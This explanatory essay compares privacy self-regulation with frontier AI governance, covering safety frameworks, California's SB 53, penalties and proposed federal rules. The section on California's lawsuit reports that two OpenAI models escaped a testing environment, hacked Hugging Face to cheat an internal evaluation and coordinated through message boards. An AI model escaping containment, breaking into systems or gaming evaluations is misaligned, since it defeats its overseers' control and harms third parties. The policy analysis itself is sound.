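Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) describes a companion study by the same researchers of accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution. On average, these became less common at sites that committed to police themselves. The improvement was clear at sites with clean records, but there was no sign of it at sites with worse ones. Regulators also inspected self-policing sites less. Fewer inspections save money where a site can be trusted, but they reduce the pressure on sites with bad records to keep their promises.

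Neither study was an experiment. Regulators choose which sites to inspect, and managers who already take pollution seriously may be more likely to volunteer, so some of the difference could come from the sites themselves. But the results agree with the pollution studies of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme.

The studies suggest that an internal privacy programme and outside enforcement work better together than either would alone. They also suggest that regulators should trust a programme least at a company that has already broken the law, which is where the FTC most often orders one.

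### Persuade first, punish later

Short and Toffel's results leave a regulator with a problem. Threats can turn a willing company into a grudging one, but a cynical company will exploit a regulator that never threatens it. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, offers a way to deal with both kinds of company without knowing in advance which is which. The regulator starts with advice and persuasion. If the company resists, the regulator moves to a warning, then civil penalties, then criminal ones, and finally suspends or cancels the company's licence. If the company begins to cooperate, the regulator becomes lenient again.

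Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid, because most cases should end at the bottom. The mild measures work partly because the company knows about the severe ones. A regulator that can only impose small fines has little to back up its advice, and one that can only close a company is also weak, because everyone knows it will hardly ever use that power.

One proposal aims to stop managers from quietly ignoring their own compliance staff. A company would write its own rules, a regulator would approve them, and an internal compliance group would enforce them. Management could still overrule the group, but the group's director would have to tell the regulator each time. A director who failed to do so would commit a crime.

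Some evidence supports starting gently. *Trust and Compliance* (1994), Braithwaite and Toni Makkai's study of Australian nursing home inspections, found that compliance improved by the next inspection at homes whose managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. The best evidence for the harsher steps is probably the simulation of air pollution rules discussed earlier, which favoured tougher treatment of repeat offenders. Neither study tested the whole pyramid.

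The method also depends on repeated contact. An inspector who returns to a nursing home can see whether the manager kept a promise, but a privacy regulator may never visit most of the websites it regulates. France's cookie campaign followed the method fairly closely, except that the regulator fined the largest companies without first ordering them to comply.

The FTC's enforcement pyramid has large gaps. The agency has few sanctions between a first order without a penalty and a penalty of billions of dollars, and companies hold no licence that it could suspend. Its proposed freeze on Meta's product launches would be near the top of the pyramid, but litigation has held it up since 2023. A company that sees escalation take that long has less reason to respond to persuasion.

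### Signs of a real programme

These studies suggest four things to look for in an internal programme. Each has a weaker version that looks similar on paper.

| Sign | Weaker version | What an outsider could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a launch | Reviewers give advice | Which products did reviewers stop or change, and how often did managers overrule them? |
| Access to evidence | The product team fills in a questionnaire | Can reviewers inspect the code and trace the data themselves? |
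| Protection for staff who report faults | A hotline that managers control | Did the people who reported faults still have their jobs a year later? |
| An auditor the company cannot choose or dismiss alone | The company picks the auditor and can replace it | Who appoints, pays and removes the auditor? |

Reviewers who can stop a launch avoid Waldman's access trap, because their power does not depend on staying popular with the product team. But the number of stopped launches is hard to interpret. If reviewers never stop anything, engineers may have learned to avoid bad ideas, or the reviewers may be afraid to object. The changes reviewers demanded and the decisions managers overruled are more informative.

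Access to evidence matters because a product team cannot report faults it has not noticed, such as the Messenger Kids errors.

Employees often know about a problem before anyone else does. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed about one in six, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission had. Of the employees named publicly, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed. Privacy staff may also find that no law protects them, a risk that Attaullah Baig's lawsuit against Meta illustrates.

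The evidence on auditors is the strongest because it comes from a randomised experiment. Many large factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) covered 473 of them. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The others were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that some of their measurements would be repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

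The experiment combined random choice of auditors, a changed fee and repeat measurements, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Chimney smoke is also easier to measure than the use of data. Still, the factories' own auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit, as one would expect of auditors who want to be rehired. Under the 2020 order, Meta's assessor falls between those auditors and the ones in the experiment, because the company pays its assessor but cannot choose or dismiss one alone.

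### An ordinary product decision

Suppose a messaging company wants to suggest friends to its users by uploading their phone contacts. The product team expects this to bring in many new users and wants to launch in three weeks.

The team writes on a privacy form that the app will use contacts only to suggest friends and will ask each user for permission. In a weak programme, a reviewer reads the form, asks for a clearer permission screen and approves the feature. In a real one, the reviewer also uploads a test phone's contacts and follows the data through the company's systems. She finds that the app keeps the numbers of people who have never joined, and that the advertising department can read them. The team had filled in the form honestly, but it had reused a database without knowing who else had access to it.

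She refuses approval until the team deletes non-users' numbers and moves the rest to a separate database, which will take two months. If she can only advise, the team will probably launch on time and promise to fix the problem later. If the company's release software needs her approval, the team must make the change or ask a senior executive to overrule her. The executive may do so but must record the reason, which the board's privacy committee and the auditor will both see.

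The team makes the change and launches. Four months later, an engineer notices that a backup restores users' deleted contacts overnight. Reporting this will embarrass his manager, who is about to receive a bonus for the feature's growth. He is more likely to report it if he can go directly to the privacy committee, and if a colleague who did so before still works there.

At the end of the year, the auditor chooses some features to test without telling the company which. She creates accounts on the messaging app, uploads invented contacts, deletes them and checks a week later whether they are gone. If the engineer kept quiet, this is the company's last chance to learn about the fault from someone other than a customer or a hacker. An auditor who feared losing the contract could instead have read the deletion policy and truthfully reported that it existed, without testing whether the app followed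 it.

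## Does the evidence from privacy carry over to AI developers?

An auditor can find out within a week whether a messaging app deletes contacts. No test shows as quickly whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, or would break into other computers if its developer's controls failed. The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, have mostly decided for themselves how to look for such dangers. Since 2023, most of the leading ones have published safety frameworks, which explain what dangers they test for and how they will respond to any they find.

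A safety framework usually sets thresholds. For example, the developer promises to add safeguards before release if tests suggest that a model could help with serious cyberattacks. The developer chooses the tests and judges the results, so the framework is the published part of an internal programme.

The newest joint promise is the accord on "super intelligence" that President Trump and six AI companies signed in late September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord creates no binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala), though *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

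### The new AI laws

Four laws now add binding duties for the largest developers.

| Law | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 15 days |
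| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Duties similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit |

New York's date looks firm, since The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the state had opened registration for developers. The EU has moved to postpone the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but not its rules for the general-purpose models that frontier developers build. General-purpose models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits as the first that any state has required of frontier developers.

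The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the only one of the three state laws already in force. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

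SB 53 then requires the company to follow its own framework. This goes further than the FTC's usual power to punish a broken promise, because a company can no longer avoid legal risk by promising nothing. But the company still writes the promises, and it can weaken them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Lauren Edelman worried that companies end up defining the laws that govern them, and SB 53 gives them that role explicitly.

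*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this design on the grounds that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be wrong, while waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies choose their methods but makes them disclose evidence that later laws can use. The argument is reasonable if the government can check these disclosures, but the report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

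### Did AI companies keep their voluntary promises?

The most careful study of this question is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They split eight commitments that AI companies made from July 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models or ran a programme to detect insider threats. They scored all 16 signatories on what each company itself had made public by the end of 2024.

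The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its models. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some signatories also barely develop models of their own. But a high score does not show that the promise changed anything, since a company could have been doing the same things already. Wang and colleagues mainly blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and included no way to monitor compliance.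 As with the advertising industry's codes, outsiders could not tell whether companies were complying or only presenting themselves well.

AI developers have both tightened and loosened their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company, under some conditions, relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's original 2023 framework committed the company to pausing training if its safety measures could not keep up. According to Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the company dropped that commitment in February 2026, partly because it saw little sense in pausing while competitors continued.

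Both companies have also become stricter. OpenAI paused some internal work on a model called Astra in August 2026 until it had better security, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access like its employees have, and in November it delayed training its next model. These steps required money or time, so they are more than symbolic compliance. But in February Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause, so only its own judgement constrained it in November, and that judgement can change again.

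### The first accusation under SB 53

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and the group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

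OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said the safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and thought the wording was clear.

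The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public since, so the allegation remains unproven. It does reveal a weakness in the law, which excuses a misleading statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith but has no such excuse for breaking a framework. A company accused of breaking its framework will therefore want to argue about what the framework means. Vague wording makes that easier, so lawyers who notice this will write vaguer frameworks.

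The Midas Project found the apparent gap by comparing two documents that OpenAI had published. It could have made the same comparison before 2026, but OpenAI would have risked only embarrassment and perhaps a deception case.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A more serious case began in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that they were apparently looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation, and that they had coordinated through message boards.

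OpenAI was already under a special legal duty. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The committee did not prevent the escape, much as Facebook's privacy programme under the 2012 order did not prevent the misuse of friends' data.

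California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state also argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance, the legal theory that worked for New Mexico against Meta (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

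It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the hack. The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed. An incident without injuries counts if it causes catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company might or might not meet this last test.

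In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by requiring developers to monitor models for such behaviour during training and testing. A year earlier it had lobbied against SB 53. In a letter to the governor, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The legislature passed a much narrower version, which lets the state accept equivalent federal rules only for reporting incidents. OpenAI changed its position after an embarrassing failure and while California was investigating, so the change is weak evidence of what it would have supported otherwise.

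### Eight minutes of revenue

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. New York's cap is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have set those caps at $10 million and $30 million.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue. The company made an operating loss that quarter, so revenue overstates what it could comfortably pay, but $1 million would still not be a burden.

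As with Meta, it is better to compare the penalty with the gain. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 1%, and finishing a promised safety test would delay the model's release by a week. Skipping the test would bring in about $13 million of extra revenue. A $1 million fine, even if certain and immediate, would not deter a company that cared only about money.

Counting violations separately might make the fine larger, as it did when New Mexico's juries counted the people affected. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, but it penalises missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow a framework. A court would probably count only one or two violations for most of these.

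The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for developers of general-purpose models. At its recent pace, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion in a year, and 3% of that is about $2 billion.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time to earn it at Anthropic's pace in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
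| AI Act, 3% of a year at that pace | about $2 billion | 11 days |

Even this formula can lag behind a fast-growing company, because the AI Act uses turnover from the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A 3% fine based on a year at that pace would be about $168 million, which the company now earns in less than a day.

SB 53's fines are small, but it leaves other laws in place, so a developer could also face damages claims or a suit like California's against OpenAI. A finding that a company had broken its own framework could be useful evidence in those cases, and might worry customers and investors more than the fine does. The workplace safety agency's press releases achieved more than its penalties, and AI developers may have more reputation to lose than Facebook did over privacy, because they sell to businesses that care about security.

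### What carries over from privacy

The lessons about auditors from Facebook's assessments and the Gujarat experiment apply almost unchanged to AI developers. Illinois will have to avoid auditors who depend on the developer for their next contract. Auditors will also need to rerun some of the developer's tests, preferably on models the company uses internally as well as those it sells.

Evaluators need access to evidence. Those who work inside the company, see internal messages and can use unreleased models would be in the same position as a privacy reviewer who traces the data herself. Anthropic has voluntarily begun such an arrangement, and the White House accord encourages similar steps. Neither prevents a developer from ending an evaluator's access after an unwelcome finding. That protection is one of the main things a law could add.

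Secrecy could limit what the public learns. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months by default. California's public records law exempts those summaries and all incident reports. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly report that combines incidents and removes companies' names. Some of this secrecy has sound security reasons, but the public may know as little about a developer's failures as it knows about the "gaps and weaknesses" in Facebook's programme.

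The FTC's changes to Meta's order have been delayed since 2023. Such delays matter even more in AI, where the problem can change in six months. OpenAI first rated a model as high risk for cybersecurity in February 2026, and by August it thought Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated attacks by itself. A remedy imposed in 2030 for a model from 2026 would apply to a product that nobody uses any more.

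California has moved faster so far. It sued OpenAI about four months after the hack, but took more than seven years to sue over Cambridge Analytica. It had prepared for the OpenAI suit by building an AI accountability programme, as Reuters reported in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The case could still last years, because OpenAI can afford to keep litigating. Governments can act sooner by stopping a product directly. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) for June covers both the launch of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its federal suspension.

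SB 53 does little to hold executives personally accountable, since it neither fines them nor requires them to certify anything. It does more to protect employees. A developer may not punish staff responsible for managing critical safety risks for reasonably reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An AI safety researcher in California would therefore start from a stronger position than Attaullah Baig did against Meta. An engineer outside the safety team would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

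Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. A chief executive who received those reports would find it harder to claim ignorance later, which was Richard Scrushy's defence over HealthSouth's false accounts.

### Harm that no fine can repair

Privacy harms are often permanent for the person who suffers them, but the company survives to pay. A catastrophic AI accident could cost more than its developer is worth. Steven Shavell described the general difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Let a be the yearly chance of an accident, D the damage, W everything the company could lose and C the yearly cost of preventing the accident. Prevention is worth it for society when

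C < aD

but a company that cares only about its own losses will pay for it only when

C < a × min(D, W)

Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage, and the developer is worth $1 trillion. Society should be willing to spend up to $10 billion a year on prevention. The developer would spend at most $1 billion, even if courts were certain to take everything it had. A larger fine would not raise that limit, because the developer cannot lose more than it is worth.

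Penalties for such harm must therefore apply to earlier conduct, such as skipping a test or hiding a warning sign, or a regulator must be able to stop the activity beforehand. Privacy law has mild versions of both, in the GDPR's fines for failing to carry out risk assessments and the FTC's proposed freeze on Meta's launches. However, a regulator with the power to stop a model's release will sometimes block a harmless one, delaying any good it could do.

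There is also reason to expect more from AI developers' own programmes than from privacy programmes. Privacy violations mostly hurt users and often profit the company, while a model that escapes and attacks other companies profits nobody. The chemical industry's voluntary code seems to have prevented accidents at members' plants even though it did not reduce their pollution. AI developers likewise have a strong interest in keeping control of their models. But competition weakens that interest, because a developer that slows down loses customers at once and might never have had an accident anyway.

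### Standards, assessors and foreign rivals

An auditor can check a company's accounts against settled rules, but AI safety has few such rules. OpenAI and its critics could not agree on whether a model had long-range autonomy because nobody has a definitive test for it. Thresholds based on computing power are easier to check but go out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but they would change only if the legislature acted on the agency's advice.

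Qualified assessors are scarce too, and the developers compete to hire them. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports, and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, which the state office badly needs, but they also mean that an assessor may be judging a future employer. The problem was milder in privacy, because many accounting and consulting firms could at least attempt the work.

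International competition is the other big difference. A weaker privacy law abroad rarely endangers people at home, whereas a dangerous model could harm them wherever it was built. Strict rules at home could therefore increase the risk if they merely shifted development to careless companies elsewhere. But relocating may not free a company from those rules, since the GDPR reaches foreign companies that serve Europeans, and a developer that left California would still want Californian customers. The argument is strongest against rules that slow development for years, and gives little reason to oppose a duty to report an incident within 15 days.

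### Amodei's proposals and their critics

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside tests and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

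Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also still believes that companies can lead by voluntary example. He writes that other companies become much more interested in a responsible practice when recruits tell them it is why they chose Anthropic. This is plausible, but Amodei has an obvious interest in the claim, and the mechanism works only for practices that recruits can see.

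To show it was serious, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One company's restraint causes little delay while others continue, which is a good argument for a rule that binds them all.

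Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term means an industry shaping regulation to serve itself, often by burdening smaller rivals. Sacks had objected more specifically in October to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. But the draft applied to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and he expected it eventually to cover most of Silicon Valley.

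Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, raised a similar concern about OpenAI's request for stricter rules in California. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could form a "moat" around established developers, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned the governor in 2025 that small companies often cannot absorb such costs. SB 53 already addresses this concern by applying its heaviest duties only above $500 million of revenue. A federal law could combine a low computing threshold with a similar revenue test. Incumbents' motives are a reason to read their drafts closely, but a rule that helps them can still reduce the danger.

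Other critics think Amodei is asking for too little, or is the wrong person to be asking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to letting the industry police itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so a race to match them would not make AI safe. He observes that when doing the right thing would hurt the company, it sometimes does it and sometimes doesn't.

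Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that obeying a safety law should not protect a developer from being sued for carelessness, and that a federal law should mostly leave states free to be stricter. Both points matter for deterrence, and the second may soon become urgent. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that federal legislation had largely stalled but that Democrats would take control of Congress in January 2027. They may still need the agreement of a White House that opposes strict regulation, and one likely condition is a limit on state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal compromise could leave developers in California with fewer duties than they have now.
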